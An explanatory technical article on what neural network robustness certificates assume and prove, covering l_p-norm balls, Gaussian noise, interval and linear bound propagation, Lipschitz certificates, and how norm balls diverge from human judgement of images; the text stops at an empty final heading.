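# What neural network robustness certificates assume: Gaussian noise, l_p-norm balls and ReLU networks

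## What a robustness certificate states and what it assumes

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays the same, or stays within safe limits, when its input changes in some stated way. Researchers began looking for such proofs after the discovery of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered very slightly and that the network then gets wrong. Many early defences worked only until someone devised a stronger attack. In their survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) trace the interest in certificates to this contest between attacks and defences, because a certificate covers every attack of the stated kind, including those not yet invented. Some researchers have since asked for certificates against random disturbances too, such as sensor noise.

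Proofs about neural networks are hard, so most methods make simplifying assumptions. Some consider only input changes within an l_p-norm ball, some work with Gaussian noise, and some accept only networks built from ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero.

### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input x, for instance an image written as a list of n pixel values, and computes one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be the original input, c the class that the network predicts for it, and t some rival class. The margin function is the difference between the two scores:

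g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x)

The predicted class scores higher than class t when g(x) is positive. A classifier with ten classes has nine margin functions, one for each rival to the predicted class, and a full proof must cover all of them. The same idea applies to networks that do not classify. In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi give each output y a safety level a·y + b, where the application determines a and b, and count the output as safe when that level is nonnegative. The margin is a special case of this safety level.

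To say how far an input has moved, one needs a measure of the change v = x − x₀. Four are common:

- l_1, the sum of the absolute changes: ‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|
- l_2, the ordinary straight-line distance: ‖v‖₂ = √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)
- l_∞, the largest single change: ‖v‖∞ = max(|v₁|, |v₂|, …, |vₙ|)
- l_0, the number of entries that change at all: ‖v‖₀ = the count of i with vᵢ ≠ 0

The vector v = (0.3, −0.4, 0) has an l_1 norm of 0.7, an l_2 norm of 0.5, an l_∞ norm of 0.4 and an l_0 "norm" of 2. The l_0 "norm" is not a true norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, and 2v has the same number of nonzero entries as v.

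An l_p ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every input x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε. In two dimensions, the l_1 ball is a diamond, the l_2 ball is a disc and the l_∞ ball is a square. A certified radius means little without its norm, because the same change can have very different sizes in different norms. If each of the 784 pixels of a small image changes by 0.1, the l_∞ distance is 0.1, the l_2 distance is 2.8 and the l_1 distance is 78.4.

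### Two kinds of claim

A worst-case certificate proves that

g(x) > 0 for every x in S,

where S is the input set, the collection of changed inputs that the certificate covers. A probabilistic certificate concerns a random input X and proves that

P(g(X) > 0) ≥ 1 − τ,

where τ is the failure probability that the user will tolerate. If the random input never leaves S, the worst-case claim implies the probabilistic one. The reverse implication fails, as a toy case with two pixels shows. Suppose each pixel can change by up to 1 in either direction, and the margin is g = 1.5 − v₁ − v₂. When both pixels rise by 1 the margin is −0.5, so the worst-case claim is false. Now let the two changes be independent and uniform on the interval from −1 to 1. The margin drops to zero or below only in the corner where v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1.5, a triangle of area 0.125 inside a square of area 4. The prediction therefore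 survives with probability of about 0.969, and the probabilistic claim is true for τ = 0.05 (though not for τ = 0.01).

The gap between the claims widens with more pixels. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, each can change by at most 0.1, and the margin is a constant m minus the sum of all the changes. In the worst case, every pixel changes by 0.1 in the direction that reduces the margin, so m must exceed 78.4. Independent changes that are symmetric around zero mostly cancel. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses Hoeffding's inequality for noise of this type. Here the inequality puts the failure probability at no more than exp(−m²/15.68), so m = 10.5 is enough for τ = 0.001. This smaller margin depends on independence, since the changes would not cancel if different lighting brightened all the pixels together.

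Trained networks show the same thing. Anderson and Sojoudi tested two small handwritten-digit classifiers, one with two hidden layers and one with three, each layer having 20 neurons. Over ten test images, the l_∞ distance to the nearest misclassified input averaged about 0.07, according to an exact solver. At least one of the ten images must therefore have a misclassified input within 0.1, so no worst-case certificate of radius 0.1 can be correct for that image. Their method nevertheless certified all ten images on both networks under uniform noise over the ball of radius 0.1, with τ = 0.001.

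Which claim a user should want is disputed, or at least depends on the application. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that the worst-case notion is too strong for non-malicious settings because practical networks are unlikely to satisfy it and a failure at a very improbable input may be acceptable. Anderson and Sojoudi appeal to a safety guide of the International Organization for Standardization, which sets tolerable risk as the goal because absolute safety does not exist. They also concede that a high-probability certificate "may completely fail in the presence of adversaries". An attacker will deliberately choose an input in the bad corner of the square, however small it is, so a certificate that covers random noise offers no protection against attacks.

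When a probabilistic certificate compares the predicted class with several rival classes, the failure probabilities can add up. If each of nine margin functions fails with probability at most 0.001, the prediction may fail with probability up to 0.009. To keep the total at or below τ, the user has to divide τ among the rivals.

The literature also calls a method "probabilistic" when it computes certificates from random samples, since an unlucky sample can produce a false certificate. Li and colleagues use the word this way even for a verifier that proves a worst-case claim. The probability that the computed certificate is correct is its confidence, 1 − δ. Weng and colleagues, however, use "99.99% confidence" to mean 1 − τ, and their calculation uses no sampling. The certificates for the digit classifiers above have τ = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, so with 99.999 percent confidence, the prediction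 survives at least 99.9 percent of the noise.

### What a failed certificate means

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true one. Soundness makes the output a proof, so method designers give up completeness first. Li and colleagues report that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the known algorithms can take time exponential in the size of the network. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

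Incomplete methods work with a relaxation, a simpler description of the network that covers everything the network can do and possibly more. The smallest margin over the relaxation is a lower bound on the true smallest margin. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains that positive lower bounds on the score differences for all rival classes form a certificate. The incomplete method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest possible values through each operation of the network.

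A lower bound below zero leaves open whether the network is safe, because the unsafe point may lie in the part that the relaxation added. Anderson and Sojoudi give an example in which a network applies ReLU to each of its two inputs. The inputs fill the l_1 ball of radius 1 around (1, 0), and an output counts as safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5. ReLU never produces a negative number, so every output is safe. The outputs fill a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). The smallest disc containing that triangle has its centre at (1, 0) and radius 1, so its second coordinate goes down to −1. Because the disc includes unsafe points, using it to describe the outputs cannot certify this safe network.

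When an incomplete verifier fails to certify a network, either the network is not robust or the verifier's bound is too loose, and the user cannot tell which. Li and colleagues observe that the bound is often too loose, because complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small networks trained with strong empirical defences, while most incomplete verifiers cannot. If a complete verifier finishes without certifying the network, an adversarial input exists, but if it runs out of time, the user still doesn't know whether there is one.

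A single misclassified sample from the input set refutes the worst-case claim but leaves the probabilistic claim undecided, because the probability of failure may still be within the limit τ. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate how often failures occur. If their method finds no violation, it provides only a statistical estimate, not a proof that none exists.

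Verifiers of probabilistic claims can also be complete or incomplete. *BaB-prob* (2025) tests several of them on toy networks for which the correct answers are known. Two that split the problem into cases matched every answer, while PROVEN and a method based on semidefinite programming (a type of convex optimization over matrices) were incomplete.

### Three choices, and two uses of Gaussian noise

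The choice of input set, input distribution and network architecture determines what a certificate covers. Most authors use an l_p ball as the input set. This choice amounts to a threat model, an account of what can happen to the input. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that natural shifts in the data may not imply the threat model that a guarantee requires.

The input distribution matters only for claims about random inputs. Mangal and colleagues expect the true distribution to be unknown usually, and propose using a standard one instead. This is practical, but the guarantee then holds for the standard distribution, and someone still has to argue that the real one resembles it. Sampling does not remove the problem, because Anderson and Sojoudi need samples of the noise the network will actually receive, and they list a mismatch between sampled and actual noise as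 a source of error.

A network's architecture determines which proof techniques can be used. In Li and colleagues' 2020 classification, every complete method applied to feed-forward ReLU networks.

Gaussian noise has two largely unrelated roles in robustness certification. In randomized smoothing, the certifier adds the noise on purpose. It feeds many noisy copies of the input to a classifier and takes the majority vote as the prediction. It then certifies that the prediction stays the same for every input in a ball around the original. This claim holds with confidence 1 − δ because the certifier estimates the vote from samples. The certificate does not depend on whether Gaussian noise occurs in the world, because the certifier chose the distribution and knows it exactly. A different choice would change the size or shape of the certified ball without making the Gaussian assumption false.

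Probabilistic verification assumes that the noise already exists. Weng and colleagues attribute it to data rounding, input preprocessing and background noise from the environment. The claim that this noise is Gaussian is therefore empirical and can be wrong. If the real noise has heavier tails, or correlations that the model omits, the certificate's calculation is still correct, but it applies to noise that the network never encounters.

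### The complaint about earlier methods

*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020) introduces a sampling method for arbitrary input distributions and describes most earlier work as having "restrictions such as Gaussian noise, ℓp-norm balls, or ReLU networks". According to a companion paper, *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty* (Anderson and Sojoudi, 2020), earlier methods for random inputs restrict the network, for example to ReLU activations, or the input, for example to Gaussian or independent coordinates, and they trade theoretical guarantees against computing time.

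Earlier work by Mangal and colleagues accepts any input distribution but requires networks made of conditional affine pieces, which in practice means ReLU and similar layers. Their robustness property requires that two random inputs that are close together give close outputs with high probability. Their algorithm estimates the failure probability by sampling, with no bound on the estimate's error, and they had not finished implementing it when they published.

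PROVEN (Weng and colleagues) handles tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as ReLU, because it starts from linear bounds on the margin that exist for all of these. Its main theorem allows any distribution centred on the original input, provided that the noise stays within an l_p ball, but its explicit formulas cover only Gaussian noise or independent coordinates. Gaussian noise is unbounded and so doesn't strictly stay within the ball. PROVEN therefore caps the variance so that 99.7 percent of the noise falls inside it.

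The work of Webb and colleagues is an example of the third part of the complaint, the loss of a formal guarantee. Anderson and Sojoudi find other drawbacks in three other methods. One leads to a nonconvex optimization problem whenever the user wants a tight bound. Another depends on the network's worst-case robustness, which is itself hard to compute. The third uses semidefinite programming and had been demonstrated only on small single-layer networks.

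The longer review in *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* contains an exception to the complaint. In 2004, Zakrzewski bounded failure probabilities from samples without placing conditions on the noise or the architecture. The bound relies on the Bayesian assumption that, before any testing, every failure probability is equally likely.

The following sections cover how far the complaint still holds in 2025 and 2026. The choice of noise, at least, has been slow to change. The main experiments in *BaB-prob*, from September 2025, still test probabilistic verifiers by adding zero-mean Gaussian noise to a correctly classified input.

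## Why norm balls are easy to certify

l_p balls are appealing partly because they simplify computation. Verifiers must repeatedly compute the minimum of a linear function over the input set, and for an l_p ball a short formula gives that minimum exactly.

### The dual-norm formula

Take a linear function a·x + b, where the vector a holds the coefficients and b is a constant. Its smallest value over the ball of radius ε around x₀ is

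a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ‖·‖_p. The l_p norm measures the change in the input, and its dual measures the coefficients. The l_2 norm is its own dual, while l_1 and l_∞ are dual to each other (1/∞ counts as 0). The formula requires p ≥ 1, so it does not cover l_0.

To derive it, write x = x₀ + v. Only the term a·v depends on the change, and Hölder's inequality states that |a·v| ≤ ‖a‖_q‖v‖ₚ. Since ‖v‖ₚ is at most ε, the term cannot fall below −ε‖a‖_q. Some change in the ball always reaches this value:

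- For l_∞, every entry moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the function.
- For l_2, the input moves a distance ε in the direction opposite to a.
- For l_1, the whole budget ε goes to the entry with the largest coefficient in absolute value.

Suppose a = (3, −4), the function equals 2 at x₀, and ε = 0.1. The minimum is 2 − 0.7 = 1.3 over the l_∞ ball, 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 over the l_2 ball, and 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 over the l_1 ball.

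A few other sets have such formulas, including boxes with a different width for each pixel. In general, though, the verifier has to run a separate optimization for each linear function. If linear inequalities describe the set, this is a linear program. If the set is not convex, a solver may stop at a local minimum, which doesn't establish a lower bound over the whole set. Even restricting an l_2 ball to the valid range of pixel brightness means that the minimum has to be found by numerical search.

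This matters because verifiers need many minima. The methods below compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, so a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 20,000 bounds for one image and one radius. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, compared their method Fast-Lin, which uses the formula, with methods that solve linear programs. On larger networks Fast-Lin was 33 to 14,000 times faster, and its certified radii usually differed from theirs by around 10 percent. Those methods used linear programs to describe the network more precisely, not to handle a more complicated input set, but the times give some idea of how long a solver takes.

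### Interval bounds

The activations between a network's linear layers make its margin function nonlinear, so the formula does not apply directly. Interval bound propagation instead encloses the possible values of each layer in an axis-aligned box. This takes only two forward passes, as *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) explains.

A weighted sum is lowest when every input with a positive weight takes its lowest value and every input with a negative weight takes its highest. An activation that never decreases, such as ReLU, maps the ends of its input interval to the ends of its output interval.

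Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the margin function

g(x) = 1.25 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The original input is x₀ = (0, 0), where the margin is 1.25. The input set is the l_∞ ball of radius 0.5 around x₀, so each coordinate lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Both preactivations (the numbers that enter the ReLUs) then lie between −1 and 1, and both ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 1. The interval lower bound on the margin is therefore 1.25 − 1 − 1 = −0.75, which is negative and so does not certify robustness.

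The network is in fact robust on this ball. When both preactivations are positive, the ReLU outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 1. When only one is positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, which is also at most 1. The minimum margin is therefore 0.25, reached at (0.5, 0). The interval bound is too low because it bounds each preactivation separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. It therefore allows both to equal 1 at once, which would require x₁ = 1, outside the ball.

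Interval bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that with a suitable loss function and training schedule, a network adapts until its interval bound is tight. This doesn't help someone who has to certify an existing network without retraining it.

### Linear bound propagation

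Linear bounds preserve some of the neurons' dependence on shared inputs. For each neuron, the verifier computes two linear functions of the original input that bound the neuron's value from below and above throughout the input set. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a widely used version of this method. The verifier DeepPoly uses essentially the same kind of bounds.

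ReLU needs attention only when its preactivation z can be either negative or positive. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on z. If l ≥ 0, ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. Both cases are already linear. If l < 0 < u, two straight lines enclose the function:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line passes through (l, 0) and (u, u). It is valid because ReLU is convex, so its graph between these points lies on or below the chord connecting them. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be chosen. Fast-Lin makes the two lines parallel by setting α = u/(u − l). Zhang and colleagues choose α = 1 when u ≥ |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and ReLU.

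The full procedure goes as follows:

1. Compute l and u for every neuron in the first hidden layer. These preactivations are linear functions of the input, so the dual-norm formula gives the exact values.
2. Choose the lines for every ReLU in that layer.
3. Write each preactivation in the next layer as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs. For a lower bound, replace each ReLU that has a positive weight with its lower line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its upper line. For an upper bound, do the opposite.
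4. Collect the terms. The result is a linear function of the input, and the dual-norm formula turns it into a number.
5. Repeat for each later layer, substituting backwards through all the earlier ones, until the margin itself has a lower bound.

In the two-neuron network l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2. Both ReLUs enter the margin with a negative weight, and substituting the upper line for each gives

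g(x) ≥ 1.25 − (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.25 − x₁.

The input x₂ cancels, which could not happen with intervals. The coefficients are (−1, 0), with an l_1 norm of 1, so the minimum of the linear bound over the ball is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. This is tighter than −0.75 but still not a certificate. At (0.5, 0), each ReLU outputs 0.5 while its upper line gives 0.75, and these two errors make up the whole gap between −0.25 and the true minimum of 0.25. Splitting the problem into cases where each ReLU is linear removes such errors but takes more computing time.

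For a general radius ε, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 1.25 − 4ε with intervals and 1.25 − 3ε with lines, while the true minimum is 1.25 − 2ε. Intervals therefore certify radii below 0.3125 and lines certify radii below about 0.417, although the prediction stays the same at every radius below 0.625. In deeper networks, the bound depends on ε in a more complicated way because each line depends on l and u, so Zhang and colleagues find the largest certifiable radius by binary search.

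They also recommend bounding the margin directly. A verifier that separately bounds the predicted class's score from below and the rival's score from above may combine two extremes that occur at different inputs. Subtracting the two rows of final-layer weights before computing the bound avoids this.

Tighter bounds take more computation. For m layers of n neurons each, CROWN's computation grows in proportion to m²n³, whereas an ordinary prediction takes about mn² multiplications. This was still practical in 2018. On a four-layer network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, CROWN needed less than four seconds per image on one processor thread. Its average certified radius was 1.88 in l_1, 0.228 in l_2 and 0.00997 in l_∞, about 20 percent larger than Fast-Lin's. Each radius guarantees only that the prediction won't change to one randomly chosen class out of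 the nine others.

### Lipschitz certificates

Another approach bounds how fast the margin can change anywhere. A function g has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the l_p norm if

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ₚ for all inputs x and x′.

If the margin g has Lipschitz constant L in the l_p norm, then g(x) ≥ g(x₀) − L‖x − x₀‖ₚ. The margin therefore stays positive whenever ‖x − x₀‖ₚ < g(x₀)/L, so the certified radius is g(x₀)/L.

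The Lipschitz constant L depends on the norm. For a linear function a·x + b, the smallest valid constant is ‖a‖_q, so this certificate reproduces the dual-norm formula. For other differentiable functions, it is the largest dual norm of the gradient. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines the constant with one norm for inputs and possibly another for outputs, since its value depends on both.

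Usually the known Lipschitz constant L is for the whole vector of class scores rather than for a margin. In l_2, the difference between two scores can change up to √2 times as fast as the vector, so the certified radius is the margin between the two highest scores divided by √2·L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to l_p norms by replacing √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor is 2 for l_∞ and 1 for l_1.

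Finding a good value of L is difficult. Computing the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, as *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes. The easy alternative is to multiply the layers' constants. In l_2, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU's constant is 1.

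The product is a valid bound but can be far too large, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. In the two-neuron network, measured in l_∞, each linear layer has constant 2, so the product is 4 and the certified radius is 1.25/4 = 0.3125, the same as with intervals. The true constant is 2, which gives the exact radius of 0.625, but finding that constant means checking the slope for every combination of active neurons. For deep networks, Weng and colleagues found that radii from layer products were close to zero.

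Researchers therefore build networks for which the product is tight. An orthogonal matrix preserves the l_2 length of every vector, so its constant is exactly 1, and a stack of such layers has constant at most 1. Lai and colleagues construct orthogonal matrices with the formula W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a matrix that training can adjust freely. They replace ReLU with activations that sort pairs of values, because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and weakens the training signal. This approach is specific to l_2, because square matrices that preserve every l_∞ length can only reorder entries and flip signs, which is too little for a useful layer.

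Training must also enlarge the margins, because a known constant alone does not guarantee a useful radius. Brau and colleagues compare two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The margin of an ordinary network falls from 10.2 to zero within an l_2 distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

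*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) scales this approach up to two billion parameters. It keeps the matrices orthogonal during training by adjusting the update step. It also replaces convolutions with shifts of the image, based on a proof that a single-channel convolution preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The table compares its largest networks with BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, all trained without synthetic images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius, here 36/255 in l_2. This radius allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 brightness steps.

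| Test images | BRONet: accuracy | BRONet: certified | LipNeXt: accuracy | LipNeXt: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.3% | 40.2% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 49.3% | 37.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Much of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from model size. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters, slightly fewer than BRONet has, certifies 71.2 percent on CIFAR-10. Synthetic training images also help. With them, the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt reaches 81.7 percent, and BRONet reaches 40.7 percent on ImageNet, half a percentage point less than LipNeXt reaches without them.

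Larger radii remain hard to certify. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for radius 1. It classifies 41.0 percent of the images correctly and certifies 22.4 percent, while the best earlier Lipschitz network in their comparison certified 14.2 percent. All these certificates are deterministic and each takes a single forward pass.

These certificates also require L to be a true upper bound in the computer's arithmetic. The power method, a common algorithm for estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the answer from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a study by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found exploitable errors in the reference code of an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42 percent of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58, even though attacks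 found many adversarial examples within that radius. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, whose low-precision training makes the constant depend on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

### Converting a certificate to another norm

A certificate for one ball also covers every ball that fits inside it. The corners of an l_∞ ball of radius r, where every input value changes by r, are at l_2 distance r√d from the centre, where d is the number of input values. An l_2 certificate of radius R therefore covers the l_∞ ball of radius R/√d and no larger one. An l_∞ certificate of radius R covers the l_2 ball of the same radius, because that ball fits inside the l_∞ ball.

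Even an exact l_2 certificate can become loose when converted to l_∞. The two-neuron network has an exact l_2 radius of 0.625. With d = 2, this converts to an l_∞ radius of about 0.442, which is too small to certify the l_∞ ball of radius 0.5, although the network is robust there.

In CROWN's MNIST results, converting a certificate between norms loses much more in one direction than in the other. The images have 784 pixels, so the average l_2 radius of 0.228 converts to an l_∞ radius of 0.228/28 ≈ 0.0081. Direct certification gave 0.00997, about 22 percent more. In the other direction, the l_∞ radius of 0.00997 converts to an l_2 radius of 0.00997, about 23 times smaller than the 0.228 certified directly. The dual norms explain the difference. For a fixed linear bound with coefficient vector a, the ratio of the l_2 radius to the l_∞ radius is ‖a‖₁/‖a‖₂, which reaches its maximum of √d only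 when all coefficients have the same absolute value. In these networks the coefficients seem to be spread across enough pixels to bring the ratio fairly close to that maximum.

Converting a certificate from one norm to another can be the best available option. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues achieved state-of-the-art l_∞ results by converting l_2 certificates from randomized smoothing.

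Still, √d grows with image resolution. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. An l_2 radius of 1 converts to an l_∞ radius of about 0.0026, or 0.66 of a brightness step. If the image stores only whole steps, this l_∞ ball contains only the original image. The l_2 certificate covers many more images, including any that differ from the original by one step in 65,025 values.

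## What norm balls leave out and what they wrongly include

A certificate over a norm ball is useful only if the ball roughly matches the set of changed inputs that matter. For an image classifier, that set would ideally contain every altered image that still shows the same thing, and no others. An l_p ball leaves out some of these images, such as those produced by a slight movement of the camera, and if its radius is large, it also includes images of something different.

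### Harmless changes outside the ball

A 28 by 28 pixel image shows vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If the camera moves sideways by one pixel, a person sees the same pattern, but every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. All 784 pixels change by 1, so the l_∞ distance between the two images is 1, the l_2 distance is √784 = 28 and the l_1 distance is 784. These are the largest distances possible between images of this size. A ball around the original image that is large enough to contain the shifted one therefore contains every possible image, and only a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust on it.

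A milder version of the problem occurs with photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives measurements for two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had slightly rotated or shifted. A network then classified a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values in each image had changed, and the l_2 distance from the original was at least 15.83. The Lipschitz networks of the previous section certify an l_2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, which is more than a hundred times smaller.

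A faint change in lighting can also move an image outside that ball. Raising all 3,072 values by one brightness step out of 255 moves the image by about 0.22 in l_2. The choice of norm determines which harmless changes are covered. An l_∞ ball of radius 1/255 covers this lighting change, but a speck of dust that turns one white pixel black moves the image by 1, the maximum l_∞ distance, so no useful l_∞ ball covers it.

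### Images of something else inside the ball

When pixel values range from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the l_∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the uniform mid-grey image. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, so it cannot be robust at this radius around two images that it labels differently, such as a 3 and an 8. On a test set with ten equally common digits, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 10 percent.

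At smaller radii this contradiction usually disappears. If some pixel is black in one image and white in the other, no image lies within 0.4 of both. But the ball may still contain pictures that people read as another digit, because changing each pixel by up to 0.4 is enough to draw new strokes in dark grey and dim the old ones.

Sharif and colleagues tested how people label images altered by l_p distances that earlier work had used or that seemed harmless. Each of 399 participants recruited online chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and others saw images altered to fool people as well. Both kinds of alteration had similar l_p sizes. The table gives the average share of answers that matched the original label.

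| Norm and images | Distance from original | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, MNIST | under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The same distance can be almost invisible or change what people see, depending on where the image is changed. However, these distances are large by the standards of certification. An l_2 distance of 6 is more than 40 times the radius 36/255, and an l_∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255, a common radius for CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower thresholds might make it impossible to fool people.

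In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested certified networks by looking for images inside the ball that people read as a different digit while the network keeps its answer. Their automated search took an MNIST test image, found a similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size, and moved the test image towards it as far as the l_∞ radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits, and an alteration counted as successful when at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new label.

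At radius 0.3, the automated search succeeded for 21 percent of the images and the hand-made changes for 26 percent. At 0.4, the figures were 37 and 88 percent. Tramèr and colleagues then tested an existing network that had been trained with a combination of interval and CROWN bounds and had a certified accuracy of 87 percent at radius 0.4. The network gave the original label for 96 of the 100 automatically altered images but agreed with the human raters on only 63 percent of them. It agreed with the raters on 12 percent of the hand-altered images. The proof was still correct, since it guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, but the right answer had changed for these images.

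Radius 0.3 is still a standard test for MNIST. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of methods that train networks for certification, reports a best certified accuracy of 93.95 percent at this radius, which leaves about 6 percent of test images uncertified. If Tramèr's 100 images are representative, about 21 percent of test images have a version within this radius that people read as another digit. At least 15 percent of test images must then have both a certificate and such a version, and for these the certificate guarantees an answer that people would call wrong.

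Tramèr and colleagues also claim that training for l_p robustness makes this failure more common. On the successful images at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33 percent of the time, while a network trained on attacked images at the same radius (adversarial training) never agreed with them. This comparison uses few images, since only about a fifth of the attempts had succeeded. But across a series of networks, those trained at larger radii also agreed with people less. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training helped, though networks trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

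Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found the problem on CIFAR-10 at the much smaller radius of 8/255 (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). They trained a network that classified 73.71 percent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers judged 727 of these invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed its original object. For 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Assuming people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, the team put average human accuracy on the attacked test set at about 90 percent.

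That estimate is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and judging by their scores, they also misread more than a tenth of the unattacked versions of these difficult images, so the attack accounts for only part of the shortfall. But the attack was designed to cause network errors, and the images that misled people were a by-product. A deliberate search for such images might find more, as it did for the hand-made digits. Either way, label changes are not yet the main obstacle to certification at this radius, where the best certified accuracy in *CTBENCH* is about 35 percent.

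### Distances that follow human judgement

Researchers seem to have adopted l_p norms largely out of habit. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used these norms for attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a further fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected human ratings of attacked images and concluded that l_p distances do not correlate with those ratings.

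One alternative is LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in a trained network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that LPIPS distance correlates well with how easily people notice an attack. But *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, which tested people on small changes, cautions against distances based on network activations. The size of the changes may explain the disagreement, since a distance can separate obvious changes from faint ones but still rank the faint ones badly. A verifier also could not use the dual-norm formula with this kind of distance.

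No simple distance is likely to match human labels exactly. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance "aligned" if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. With such a distance, a classifier could label every image correctly by storing one example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

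A certificate needs only a radius small enough that every image in the ball keeps its label, and such a radius usually exists for clear photographs. But a smaller ball leaves out more harmless changes. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, an l_2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A ball that excludes the pineapple therefore also excludes the noise. Some verifiers avoid this tradeoff by certifying a specific kind of change, such as rotation, over a range of angles.

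### Performance on changes outside the ball

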